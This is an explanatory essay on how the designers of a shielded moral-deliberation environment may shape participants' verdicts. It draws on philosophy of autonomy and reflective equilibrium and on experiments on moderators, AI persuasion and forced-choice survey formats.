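# How to check that protected moral reflection reflects the participants and not the designers of the environment

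## What is protected reflection, and how could its design decide the outcome?

Protected reflection is moral thinking that people do in a setting that its organisers shield from outside persuasion and pressure. The idea comes mainly from writers on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence. They expect people to face decisions with very long-lasting consequences, and they doubt that anyone will decide well while rivals, advertisers and persuasive AI systems compete for their attention. Participants would get time, information, people to talk to and probably AI advisers. At the end they would report their moral conclusion, or verdict.

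The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted a similar idea called the "long reflection". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. The long reflection would involve a whole civilisation, whereas protected reflection can be much smaller. For example, a hundred people spending a month in a country house would qualify. Nobody has yet built a setting for protected reflection at scale.

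Somebody would have to design protected reflection. The designers choose who takes part, what the participants read, which advisers they can consult, the agenda, the order of topics, the time available and the rules for reaching a verdict. These choices make up the environment. Even if the designers only want people to think well, their choices may settle what people conclude. The design influence is the part of a verdict that would have differed under another reasonable environment, and its size is difficult to determine.

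### Why anyone would want one

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for shielding deliberation from competition. By deliberation he means working out what one wants, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. It favours the people and ideas that win, and those may not be the ideas anyone would adopt after thinking in peace. An agreement to pause competition until deliberation is finished would have to stop economic development as well as war, because growth now gives somebody an advantage later. Christiano therefore prefers to let both continue but decouple them. In his example, Alice and Bob leave competition to AI systems that earn money for them and keep them safe. They deliberate at their own pace, and once they know what they want, they tell the systems how to use whatever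 influence the systems have gained. If the systems are competent and do what Alice and Bob intend, the competition has little effect on what either of them concludes.

There is now good evidence of this pressure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. Talking to an AI moved attitudes about 14 percentage points further than a control conversation did. The debaters, who could win bonuses of £1,000, moved attitudes 6 points less than the AI did. In a test with real donations to Save the Children, the AI's effect on donations was more than three times that of canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity.

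The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that their partner had lied. Five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid volunteers in text chats of about a quarter of an hour, so the figures don't show how far daily contact would shift a considered moral view. They do make it reasonable to want a place for reflection where nobody is trying to persuade the participants.

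Christiano doubts that walling deliberation off from competition is enough, because persuasion may not belong wholly to competition. People reconcile their differences by talking. They learn from those who have lived differently, and hearing a view from someone who takes it seriously is part of judging it. But in the same conversations, Alice can filter what she tells Bob, mislead him or play on his fears. The two could deliberate apart, but then they would stop learning from each other and might meet again as adversaries. They could agree to rules against manipulation, but then somebody would have to define manipulation. Christiano has no clean answer and expects the matter to stay messy. He also points out that any protection puts somebody at a disadvantage, such as people with money for advertising or people whose positions sound best in a shouting match. Designers who keep out advertisements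 and let in arguments have therefore made a choice that favors some views over others, though it may well be the right one.

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) sorts the literature on corrupted reflection into distortion from within and hijacking from outside. Shielding the environment from outside influence deals with hijacking, but everything the designers put inside the environment falls under distortion from within.

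### One question, several environments

Suppose groups in several environments consider the same question: should people living a thousand years from now count equally with people alive today? Each environment's organisers draw participants by lot from the same population, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Each group spends a month with its own readings, advisers and timetable, and then each participant answers yes or no. In the first environment, 70 out of 100 answer yes, compared with 40 out of 100 in the second. The organisers repeat the month several times with new groups and the gap stays about the same, so luck or one forceful speaker is a poor explanation.

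Something in the environments must have caused the difference. Yet both groups of participants may be sincere, well informed and satisfied with how they reached their view, and both teams of designers may have had no preference between the answers.

### How a design can tilt a verdict without anyone intending it

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor's long essay on what it means to be unsure about morality, contains the most useful catalogue of possible causes. Gloor divides any procedure for moral reflection into a reflection environment, which is the set of options a person has, and a reflection strategy, which is how the person uses them. His favourite environment is something like a mansion on a forest lake with a superintelligent AI adviser. There, a person can hold simulated conversations with historical figures, or run experiments on copies of themselves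 to learn what they would have valued if they had read the same books in a different order. They decide what to ask and when to stop. At the other extreme, Gloor imagines a tree of yes-or-no questions, written in advance by an AI, that would sort people into types of value much as a personality quiz does. He would not want to go through it because it gives the person too little control over the result.

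Strategies for reflection range from conservative, where people guard the convictions they already have, to open-minded, where they learn as much as they can before committing. Gloor thinks neither is best for everyone. An environment can still favour one. A deadline and a compulsory yes-or-no answer push people to form convictions, while an open-ended stay lets them put this off.

Gloor has in mind a single person who makes most of these judgment calls themselves. A hundred participants can hardly do that, because somebody has to prepare the reading list and set the closing date. So the designers make these calls instead, and much of what Gloor counts as strategy becomes part of the environment.

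The company participants keep can affect their conclusions. Years of solitude bring loneliness and boredom, which may distort a person's thinking. Other people bring the wish to impress them, and loved ones also bring sympathy for what they value. Designers who let participants bring their families for the month are probably thinking of comfort, but those participants will consider the claims of people in the year 3000 while living with their own children. A team that houses strangers in single rooms removes that influence, perhaps without noticing.

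The order of arguments can matter even when everyone eventually hears all of them. Gloor refers to a model of deliberation in which people become more attached to their principles each time they reconcile them with everything they know so far. Suppose participants in one environment spend the first week on the argument that *when* a person lives matters no more than *where*. They adjust their other views to fit this principle and become more attached to it. When they read in the third week that parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger, they treat this as an exception that needs explaining. If the weeks were reversed, they would become attached to special ties first and would instead expect a justification for impartiality across time. Every timetable has this problem because some argument has to come first.

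Framing works on a smaller scale, through the wording of individual questions. "Should future people count equally?" and "May we count people for less because of their date of birth?" ask for much the same judgment, but the second makes it sound prejudiced to deny future people equal weight. Moderators, experts and fellow participants all have to choose some wording. The number of claims participants hear for each side may matter too, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found. If an adviser has more to say for one side merely because philosophers have written more about it, participants will hear more claims for that side. However, the AI systems in those experiments were instructed to persuade, and it is unknown how much of the effect would carry over to an adviser without that aim.

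Protected reflection is meant to remove competition, and removing it also affects how participants reflect. Gloor discusses a remark by Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, that people's thinking is closely tied to showing others that they are clever, loyal or rich. Without that motive, their reflection might become purer, but it might also become more extreme and drift away from anything they could bring themselves to act on. For example, participants can give full weight to the people of the year 3000 without giving anything up inside the environment, though the same answer might mean higher taxes outside it. A participant who expected to pay those taxes would perhaps examine the argument more carefully. Christiano similarly worries that a protected community would lose the check that competition now provides by weeding out communities with bad habits of reasoning.

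The last of these judgment calls bears almost directly on the example. In Gloor's favourite environment the outside world is on pause, so there is no poverty to relieve or factory farm to close. He expects people there to be less likely to build an identity around fighting present injustice, and more likely to see themselves as guarding plans for a future utopia. A team that suspends the news for a month to spare participants distress makes the needs of living people seem less pressing relative to those of people not yet born. That might partly explain the 70 per cent.

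Gloor also raises the question of whether to enhance one's own mind during reflection, which would require more distant technology, and whether one would then trust the judgment of the person one became. All of these arguments are theoretical. They give reasons to expect the design to influence the outcome, but only experiments can estimate how much.

### Why a neutral adviser does not solve the problem

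An adviser built to favour no side could still influence participants' conclusions through its method. Gloor includes such an adviser in his mansion, but notes that nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the adviser must already have commitments about how philosophy should be done. If a participant asks which argument about future people is the strongest, an adviser that favours simple, general principles will rank impartiality across time near the top. One that treats firm reactions to particular cases as evidence will give more room to the special claims of family and neighbours. Neither is trying to promote a view about future people. An adviser that ranks nothing and describes every position at equal length must still decide what counts as a separate position, and if it lists three versions of one view separately, that view gets three times the space.

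Requests that sound harmless can make things worse. For example, Gloor notes that searching for arguments that persuade many people may turn up ones that work by exploiting quirks of the human mind.

Ord favours less design. In the discussion below Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he observes that philosophy made progress over three thousand years without a formal structure, and that formalising the process could raise the chance of getting stuck. Because he would set up no such structure, he worries less that the initial set-up will doom the result. This gives any single team less control, but participants would still be influenced by the company they keep, the order in which they meet ideas and the way those ideas are framed. Whoever is loudest or best organised would control these influences, and critics would have no plan to inspect. Dai is more pessimistic, and complains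 that the long reflection seems to imply that people's main problem is a shortage of time to think, when they are also easy to manipulate and can go astray on their own.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would move most high-stakes decisions from people to well-tested AI systems that revise their priorities in response to moral argument. Somebody would still have to design how those systems reflect, which raises the same question of whether the design decides the outcome.

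### The nearest existing practice

The mini-public is the closest thing to protected reflection that anyone has run many times. It is a group of citizens, usually picked by lot, who study a question and give a judgment on it. One form is the citizens' assembly, which typically meets over several weekends and ends in recommendations. Another is the deliberative poll. Fishkin and Luskin, two political scientists who organise such polls, survey a random sample and then bring its members together. The participants get balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups under trained moderators, and put questions from those groups to competing experts and politicians. They are then surveyed again to measure how their opinions have changed. According to Participedia, a catalogue of participatory projects, the first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, where 301 British citizens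 discussed crime for two days.

Deliberative Polling is based on the idea that ordinary polls capture surface impressions. Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* says that most people have little reason to spend time and effort becoming informed. Involve's *Deliberative Polling* says that the results of a deliberative poll serve as a guide to what the whole population would think if it had a similar chance to deliberate. That inference is safe only if the design of the weekend doesn't itself shift the results. A different and equally fair-minded team might have written briefing papers that led participants to other conclusions.

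Organisers are aware of the problem. In answers to questions about a poll on climate change, Stanford cites the balanced advisory groups that vet the papers and the very high marks that participants give to both papers and experts. Vetting secures balance between the positions that the advisory group recognises, but a position that none of its members holds can be left out without anyone objecting. High marks show that participants were satisfied, and people can be satisfied with materials that steered them.

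Evidence from mini-publics should apply fairly well to briefing papers, moderators and group discussion, since a protected environment would probably use all of them. It is much less informative about long isolation or AI advisers. A deliberative poll lasts a weekend, broadcasters may show parts of it, and the questions mostly concern policy.

### Stable, correct, or the participants' own

An observer who sees the 70 per cent and the 40 per cent might ask whether the verdicts are stable, whether they are correct, or whether they are the participants' own. People easily confuse these questions, but the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

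A verdict is stable if participants would give it again next year, or after hearing a new objection. Stability is the easiest of the three to test, because the organisers can go back and ask, but it shows the least about whether the verdict is the participants' own. Someone who grew up in a closed sect may hold its doctrines for life. In the persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect wore off, and lasting ten months did not make the remaining 1.9 points any more the listeners' own.

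Correctness concerns whether future people really should count equally. Philosophers disagree about the answer, and about whether there is one. Gloor thinks there are probably several defensible answers, none of them uniquely right. Ord is hopeful that people would eventually find the right answer, given enough time and no traps along the way. Suppose that future people should count equally, and that the first environment reached its 70 per cent through the order of its readings. Then it did better than the second at reaching the truth, but its participants may have had little influence on the result. Designers who feel sure of the right answer will be tempted to count such a result as a success.

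Whether the verdict is the participants' own depends on how much of it is explained by their values and reasons, and how much by the designers' choices. A change of mind is no evidence that the verdict isn't theirs, since people often change their minds when they learn something. Doubt is no evidence of that either, because a participant who is still torn at the end of the month may be reporting where their own thinking has led. The question is hard when a participant's values are under-defined, so that one reasonable environment would bring them to yes and another to no, and nothing about them beforehand makes either answer the real one.

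## What would make a conclusion the participants' own?

A verdict can be the participants' own without being free of all influence, since no verdict is. The philosopher John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the observation that nobody is self-made, because people's values and preferences come from influences throughout their lives. Participants in a month of protected reflection have already been shaped by their upbringing when they meet whatever the designers have prepared, so without the readings and advisers, those earlier influences would still shape their verdict.

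Arguments are influences too. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that persuading people, even rationally, is a way of having power over them. A good geography teacher wins over pupils who attend only because the law requires it, and few of them would later say that what they learned isn't their own.

A usable standard therefore has to distinguish acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Philosophy offers three candidates. The counterfactual standard is whether participants would have reached the same verdict under another reasonable design. The endorsement standard is whether they would accept the process if they understood it. The idealisation standard is what they would value if they were wise and well informed.

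### The same verdict under another design

In 1961 G. A. Cohen, later a leading political philosopher, had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate work. He tells the story in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture on how people go on believing what they were raised to believe. He picked Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers cared a lot about the difference between analytic truths, which are true just because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on something more. In his second year Cohen read a famous article by Harvard's Willard Van Orman Quine, who denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen didn't want Quine to be right, but he also didn't want to believe something just because he wanted it to be true, so he worked hard at Quine's arguments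 and decided that they were bad. But most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard sided with Quine.

Cohen thinks that, in some sense, he believes in the distinction because he went to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. Knowing a deeper case for it than outsiders do doesn't help him, since the Harvard graduates presumably know an equally deep case against it. In his view, people have good reason to prefer a belief to its rival only if they can justifiably think their grounds are better than the other side's. Many political and religious convictions fail this requirement. Cohen isn't sure whether they are all irrational or his argument contains a mistake he can't find.

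Participants in the two environments described earlier are in much the same position. Someone in the first who answered yes, as 70 per cent of her group did, may have weighed every argument carefully. She then learns that only 40 per cent of a similar group answered yes after a month in the second.

Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that such a discovery should reduce people's confidence if it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She imagines volunteers who read some data and become convinced that pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill patients. They then learn by email that subliminal cues had pushed half of them towards that conclusion. A volunteer can't argue that she must have escaped the cues because pet therapy does work. The chance that she saw them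 is one in two, so she should become less confident. Vavova thinks Cohen's actual case is plausibly similar, provided there is a fact of the matter about analytic truths. He regarded the two universities as equally good, yet students' views followed the university, so there must be an error somewhere.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people in Cohen's position need not worry, because they can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to the truth. Vavova objects that on this view people could also ignore learning that someone had hypnotised them into a belief. Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response, in which case the Oxford and Harvard graduates may all be rational. That removes part of the worry, but people can also break their own standards of reasoning, and learning about an influence may be a sign that they have.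 Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* also describes grey cases, where learning of an influence gives people reason to investigate but not to drop the belief. The participant who has just heard about the other environment could start investigating by reading the other group's materials.

The gap between two groups' results reveals little about how many individuals the environment affects. Suppose each participant could go through both environments, with no memory of one while in the other. The figures of 70 and 40 per cent imply that at least 30 people in 100 would answer differently in the two, but the number could be as high as 90, if 60 would say yes only in the first environment and 30 only in the second. Even if both environments produced 50 per cent, everyone who said yes in one might have said no in the other. Equal percentages therefore show that the design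 doesn't affect the group's overall result, but not whether it affects each person's answer.

Somebody also has to decide which designs are reasonable. Cohen notes that people who believe the earth is round have overwhelming grounds, so they needn't worry that a different upbringing would have made them think it flat. Moral questions rarely allow this kind of proof. Any verdict will pass if the designers count a design as reasonable only when it leads to the answer they favour, and hardly any will pass if they count every conceivable design, including a month of threats. Vavova's demand for independence suggests excluding a design only for faults that critics can describe without mentioning the verdict, such as false statements in the readings or too little sleep. This rule settles the clear cases, but not whether participants may bring their children, which could well affect their answer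 about future people and is hardly a fault. A panel of people who disagree about the moral question could rule on such cases more fairly than the designers, but the panel would then be helping to design the environment.

Another weakness of the counterfactual standard is that it doesn't distinguish good influences from bad ones. Suppose only the first environment's readings mention that some nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and this leads some participants to answer yes. Their verdict depends on the design, but most of them would be glad to have learned the fact.

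### Accepting the process

Christman's account of autonomy lets the person judge the influence. Mele (1993) quotes the original conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Factors that inhibit self-reflection must not explain the lack of resistance. The reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

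Christman later reformulated the account in terms of alienation, and Quante (2012) sets out the conditions in full in *Autonomous by default*. A competent person is autonomous with respect to a basic value if they wouldn't be alienated from it were they to think critically, in a variety of conditions and without distortion, about the value and the history that produced it. They would be alienated if they felt and judged that the value couldn't remain part of an acceptable story of their own life. Christman wrote mainly about desires and values, and in 1991 he left open whether his account covers beliefs. A moral verdict is partly like a value and partly like a belief, so the account may not fit it perfectly.

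Suppose a participant read about impartiality in the first week and special ties in the third, and then answered yes. The organisers show her another environment's timetable, which reversed the order, and tell her that most people there answered no. She may feel that the timetable determined her answer, and disown it. Or she may say that some argument had to come first and that she still finds this one convincing. In that case, if the other timetable would have led her to answer no, her answer is still her own by Christman's standard but not by the counterfactual standard.

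The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Christman's 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, explains that on his account people can be autonomous while living by deep commitments they don't question. A participant whose faith settled the matter on the first day may therefore own her conclusion as fully as one who changed her mind four times.

Quante thinks the condition is too weak. On the most charitable reading, Christman's test excludes only deep alienation, and many attitudes fall between that and wholehearted endorsement. A participant who feels uneasy about how an adviser persuaded her, but can live with the result, would pass. Quante prefers a default-and-challenge approach, which treats people as autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt. In protected reflection, this would put the burden on critics to find such reasons, which they could do only if the designers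 let them inspect the environment.

A more serious difficulty is that a process can cause people to accept it. Christman acknowledges in his notes that conditioning can be strong enough to make people identify with a desire even after they learn where it came from, and that someone could coherently manipulate an entire life. He therefore excludes factors that inhibit reflection. But someone has to recognise those factors, and an environment built for reflection is unlikely to look like one that inhibits it.

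Williams proposed a test that deals with this circularity more directly: if a group properly understood how they came to hold a belief, would they give it up? He saw that the answer depends on which beliefs they use to judge. If they use only their current beliefs, almost any belief passes. If they use an outsider's, the test adds little. So he starts from what people now believe and imagines them asking one question after another. Suppose participants believe that their environment is fair, and realise that they believe it only because the organisers said so. They then notice that the organisers of an unfair environment would say the same, perhaps sincerely. The assurance therefore gives them no reason to trust the environment, and they need a different one. Williams contrasts this with geography lessons, which themselves give pupils some idea of how to find things out without the teacher.

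Williams had in mind powerful people who benefit from what others believe, so his test would work well against designers who want a particular answer. It has less force against a team that had no preferred answer and put impartiality in the first week because a book happened to begin there. The test can also cast doubt on acceptance that nobody imposed. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that Williams's principle detects circular reasoning, which isn't the same as domination. For example, people may accept a state's authority because its power over others has become part of their social identity, though nobody coerced them. Similarly, participants who are proud to have been chosen for a month of serious thought could defend the process out of a pride that the process itself gave them.

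Christman and Williams ask what people would say if they understood how they came to their views. But an endorsement test can only record what participants say with the understanding they already have. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice what influenced their views.

### Reasons and other kinds of influence

Participants who learned how the environment had affected them would probably want to know whether it had given them reasons or influenced them in some other way. A rough test is whether the same method could have convinced them of anything. If an orator can bring an audience to either side of a question, the audience is responding more to the orator than to the case. Designers can try this test by swapping the weeks in which participants hear each argument. If participants favor whichever argument they hear first, the order explains much of the result. If they favor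 the argument for impartiality in either order, they are more likely to be responding to its content.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds that this test isn't enough. People become attached to their home town and their family, and they would have become attached to others had they grown up elsewhere, but hardly anyone calls that manipulation. Other influences depend entirely on their content and still look suspicious. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing, while those who have read it think it opened their eyes. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people give up all their other values for more of it, and feel that an argument has convinced them.

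Factual information is easier to classify than a vivid story about a child in the year 3000, because anyone can check whether the readings are right about how long nuclear waste lasts. The story may exploit participants' sympathy, or it may help them understand something they could previously only state. The swap test can show how an influence works, but somebody still has to judge whether it is acceptable to influence participants that way.

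### What a wiser self would value

On an idealising view, a conclusion is the participant's own if she would hold it when wise and fully informed. Carlsmith has long been drawn to a related theory, on which something is valuable for a person because they would value it after some idealising process. The theory explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, a man who dotes on a puppy would stop caring about it in that way if he learned that it was a robot without consciousness. But Carlsmith doubts that the theory can provide an authoritative standard.

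Full information might change people so much that they would no longer recognise themselves. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and computing something he can't understand, and it tells him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious, or its values may have gone wrong, and he can't find a fact that would settle which. A month in a country house is a much milder case, but if participants leave with views they would have found bizarre when they arrived, their families will also ask whether they have discovered something valuable or gone wrong.

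He also worries about indeterminacy, because there may be many equally good ways to become fully informed, and the order in which people learn things could still affect the values they end up with. Information also doesn't resolve conflicts between values. A participant could know everything about the people of the year 3000 and still not know how to weigh their claims against her own children's.

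The circularity objection concerns which of a person's wishes should determine the idealising process. If their present wishes do, those wishes may conflict, and the person can never be wrong about the process. If their idealised wishes do, somebody must already know how to idealise them. Carlsmith compares this to defining the best voting procedure as the one that the best voting procedure would elect. Approving of the process afterwards is not enough, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. More checking doesn't help either. Carlsmith imagines requiring ten copies of himself to think for a thousand years before approving each step, and asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies.

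Christiano agrees that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but defends it as a useful rule of thumb. It is meant for people who are too busy averting catastrophe or competing with each other to work out directly what is good. They can take small steps, each of which approves the next. They might first remove the risk of extinction and the worst kinds of conflict, then trust their less harried selves to decide how to continue. Carlsmith accepts this approach as reasonable, but Christiano himself thinks it soon loses its value. Once people have fixed the most obvious problems, they face hard questions about which idealisation is best. Even the early steps involve value judgments, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires or the balance of power in a group.

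Small steps would suit the start of protected reflection well, because nearly everyone would approve of enough sleep and no advertisements, while far fewer would agree on an adviser. But participants might agree to give up the news in the first week and phone calls home in the second, and by the fourth be living in a way that none of them would have accepted on arrival. Organisers could guard against this by asking participants at the outset which changes they would refuse, and by stopping for a review if any of those changes is made.

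If idealising a person's values leads to several different results, those values are under-defined. Gloor describes this as a matter of degree. Some people would remain undecided at the end of an ideal reflection, while others would confidently reach different answers in different runs. He compares morality to athletic fitness. People who set out to become as fit as possible discover that marathon runners and sprinters are both very fit, in ways that require different training. Neither choosing the marathon nor being indifferent is a mistake. Gloor thinks "doing good impartially" is open to different interpretations in the same way.

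Gloor sees no harm in under-defined values if people knowingly accept that theirs may be under-defined. It is worse when someone puts off forming convictions because they expect to discover the truth, and would have reflected differently had they known they might not. This is a reason to tell participants on the first day that another reasonable environment might lead them to different conclusions. Carlsmith and Gloor both conclude that, at some point, people have to create their values by committing to something. On that view, a participant could make a verdict her own by knowingly choosing it, though the closing date would limit how much she could consider first.

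Carlsmith takes some comfort that under-defined values may still rule a lot out. His idealised selves might disagree about much, but few of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Participants may likewise have settled views on some questions and under-defined ones on others.

### Rawls's adjustable starting point

John Rawls faced the designers' problem in a thought experiment and openly adjusted its design in light of the results. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asks which principles of justice people would agree to in an "original position", where a veil of ignorance hides their talents, social position and idea of a good life. If the principles clash with our considered judgments, we can revise the judgments or change the description of the starting point. Rawls expects this to end with a starting point that "both expresses reasonable conditions and yields principles which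 match our considered judgments" (quoted in Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

Rawls's defence against the charge of rigging the experiment is that nothing in the process is immune from revision. He counts only judgments that people make calmly, with adequate information and without an obvious personal stake, and even those may have to give way. The conditions of the starting point must also be reasonable in themselves. Some convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, serve as provisional fixed points, and a starting point that led to the opposite would need changing. On questions where people are less sure, such as the distribution of wealth, they should be more willing to follow the principles. Justification comes from the judgments, principles and conditions all fitting together, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium.

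A person's beliefs can be made coherent in more than one way. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe a woman called Oona who believes that hard work deserves a reward, that the rich should pay for a good life for everyone, and that nobody is morally responsible for their choices because determinism is true. She could adopt a roughly utilitarian principle and drop her beliefs about desert and about respecting people's economic choices. Or she could adopt a principle close to Rawls's and make smaller changes to several beliefs. Either would give her a coherent view. She chooses the second, partly because she trusts her ethical convictions more than her metaphysics. An environment that began with a week on free will might have changed her choice. The method itself also has many versions, 256 in Kauppinen and Hirvelä's scheme.

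Designers of protected reflection have less excuse for adjusting the environment than Rawls had for adjusting his starting point. His parties were imaginary, and he had stipulated their motives. He relied on the judgments of "the reader and the author", so a reader who disagrees can change the starting point and work through the argument again. A participant gets only one month in one environment. If the designers keep adjusting that environment until most people say yes, then present this as the participants' conclusion, they are reporting their own opinion.

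The designers could still use part of the method. Before the month begins, participants could write down the convictions they are surest of, leaving out the question under study, and the designers could look for faults in any environment that overturned many of them. If people came out approving of slavery, for instance, something would very probably be wrong. But people have been sure of terrible things, and an environment tuned to protect firm convictions would protect those too.

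### What a validation would have to show

How much the gap between 70 and 40 per cent matters depends on what moral claims are about, which is a question in metaethics. Moral realists hold that there is a correct answer about future people, whatever anyone concludes. With 100 participants in each environment, 90 of the 200 got it wrong if the answer is yes, and 110 did if it is no. For a realist, validating the environment therefore requires evidence that it tends to lead people to the truth, and that evidence can't assume the answer. Showing that the design had no influence would not be enough, because participants may have arrived with the same mistake, and design influence that corrected it would not be a fault.

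Constructivists think that correct moral principles are those a suitable procedure would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's approach as purely procedural in this sense, though it places the procedure within a search for equilibrium with widely shared principles. A constructivist would want an argument for the conditions that give the procedure its authority, such as fairness between participants, and evidence that the environment met them. If both environments met them and the gap remained, either the conditions are incomplete or the procedure does not settle the question.

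Subjectivists hold that what is right for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, perhaps after some idealisation. They can accept that 70 people say yes and 30 say no, since people value different things. But they would be troubled if the same person answered yes in one environment and no in the other. A validation would have to show that each participant's verdict follows from her own values, by a process she accepts. This is hard to show from group results, which in the example are compatible with anywhere from 30 to 90 people in 100 changing their answer between environments. If a participant's values are under-defined, there is no single verdict to recover. A validation could then show at most that she knew what answer she might have reached in the other environment and still chose the one she gave.

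## How far do design choices move moral conclusions?

Nobody has run the pair of month-long environments from the earlier example, but researchers have run much shorter experiments that change one feature of a setting and keep the rest the same. When they assign people to the versions at random, the difference between the groups' answers estimates that feature's influence. The estimates range from nothing detectable to almost 50 percentage points, and the largest come from surveys that take a few minutes. A month of reflection might wear these effects away or strengthen them, so the experiments are a better guide to which features matter than to how much they would matter.

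### The person running the discussion

In 2007, students in a politics course at Yale chose their coursework and exams by majority vote. Before each vote, the 107 students talked for 15 minutes in groups of four to six, each moderated by a graduate student. They didn't know that they were also in an experiment, which Spada and Vreeland describe in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013). The researchers had randomly assigned some moderators to stay neutral and others to favour one of the options. Partisan moderators read out three short scripted statements during the discussion and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Neutral moderators read three statements that expressed no opinion.

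With neutral moderators, 83 per cent of students voted for three short papers rather than one short paper and one long one. Moderators who favoured the short papers raised that share by 14 points, and those who favoured the long paper lowered it by about 20. In the second vote, nearly everyone with a neutral moderator wanted a midterm exam. Moderators who argued for a single final exam reduced that majority by about 20 points.

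The push towards the long paper remained significant in every analysis. The push towards the short papers was only weakly significant, and it was not significant once Spada and Vreeland controlled for students' earlier preferences. However, 83 per cent already favoured the short papers, which left little room for an effect to show. The analysis also treated students' votes as independent, but scripts were assigned to whole groups, whose members heard the same conversation, so the estimates are probably less certain than the paper implies.

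A rule that most organisers would consider fair had one of the largest effects. In some groups, students could speak for only a minute at a time, and nobody could speak twice until everyone had spoken once. This raised support for the unpopular long paper by about 17 points in the first discussion, whatever the moderator said, but had no detectable effect in the second.

Course requirements are very different from moral questions such as the claims of future generations. Earlier research that Spada and Vreeland cite found that deliberation changes opinions less when people are well informed or the issue is prominent, so a moderator might have less influence over firm moral convictions. But a moderator in protected reflection could also have more influence, because they would have a month, while these moderators had a quarter of an hour and a script that they said left them feeling paralysed.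 The experiment also can't separate the effect of a moderator's endorsement from the effect of the argument that came with it, so a good argument may have persuaded some of the students.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. In a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' conclusions. Opinions also moved towards the moderators' preferences, but the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, when the groups might already have influenced the moderators. Another experiment compared active moderators with passive ones, none of whom gave their views, and found no robust difference in participants' opinions. Moderators may therefore influence participants more by taking sides than by talking a lot.

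An AI facilitator could follow the same script in every group, which would remove the differences between moderators. But if it favoured one side, it would do so in every group, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the bias.

### The answers on offer

On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. The site collected 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues, who ran the study, found strong preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

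Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine's format produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. Each dilemma made visitors choose who would die, with no option to treat both sides equally (Cosmos, *How morally egalitarian are we?*). When Bigman and Gray offered that option, most people chose it and wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status. The Moral Machine site had a separate page of sliders, where visitors could choose equal treatment by leaving a slider in the middle, but the 40 million decisions came from the forced choices.

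Participants answer different questions in the two formats. In a forced choice, they decide what should break a tie, while Bigman and Gray asked whether a car should take personal characteristics into account at all. Someone can believe that cars should ignore age and still save the child if she has to pick. Her answer is sincere, but it would be a mistake to report it as her view of how much old people's lives are worth. The enormous sample makes chance variation tiny but doesn't solve this problem, because all the visitors who answered the dilemmas faced the same restriction.

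How researchers summarise the answers can also affect the conclusions. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* questions the decision to single out the three strongest preferences, because their strength varies by region. In Eastern regions, visitors cared more about sparing people who obeyed the law than about sparing the young. In Southern regions, the preference for sparing people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for sparing the young.

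The question about people living a thousand years from now allowed only yes or no. Many participants may think that future people count, but somewhat less than people alive today. Some of them will have said yes because future people matter, and others no because future people don't matter equally. The environment could affect which answer these participants chose without changing their view. A third option might therefore shrink the gap between 70 and 40 per cent considerably.

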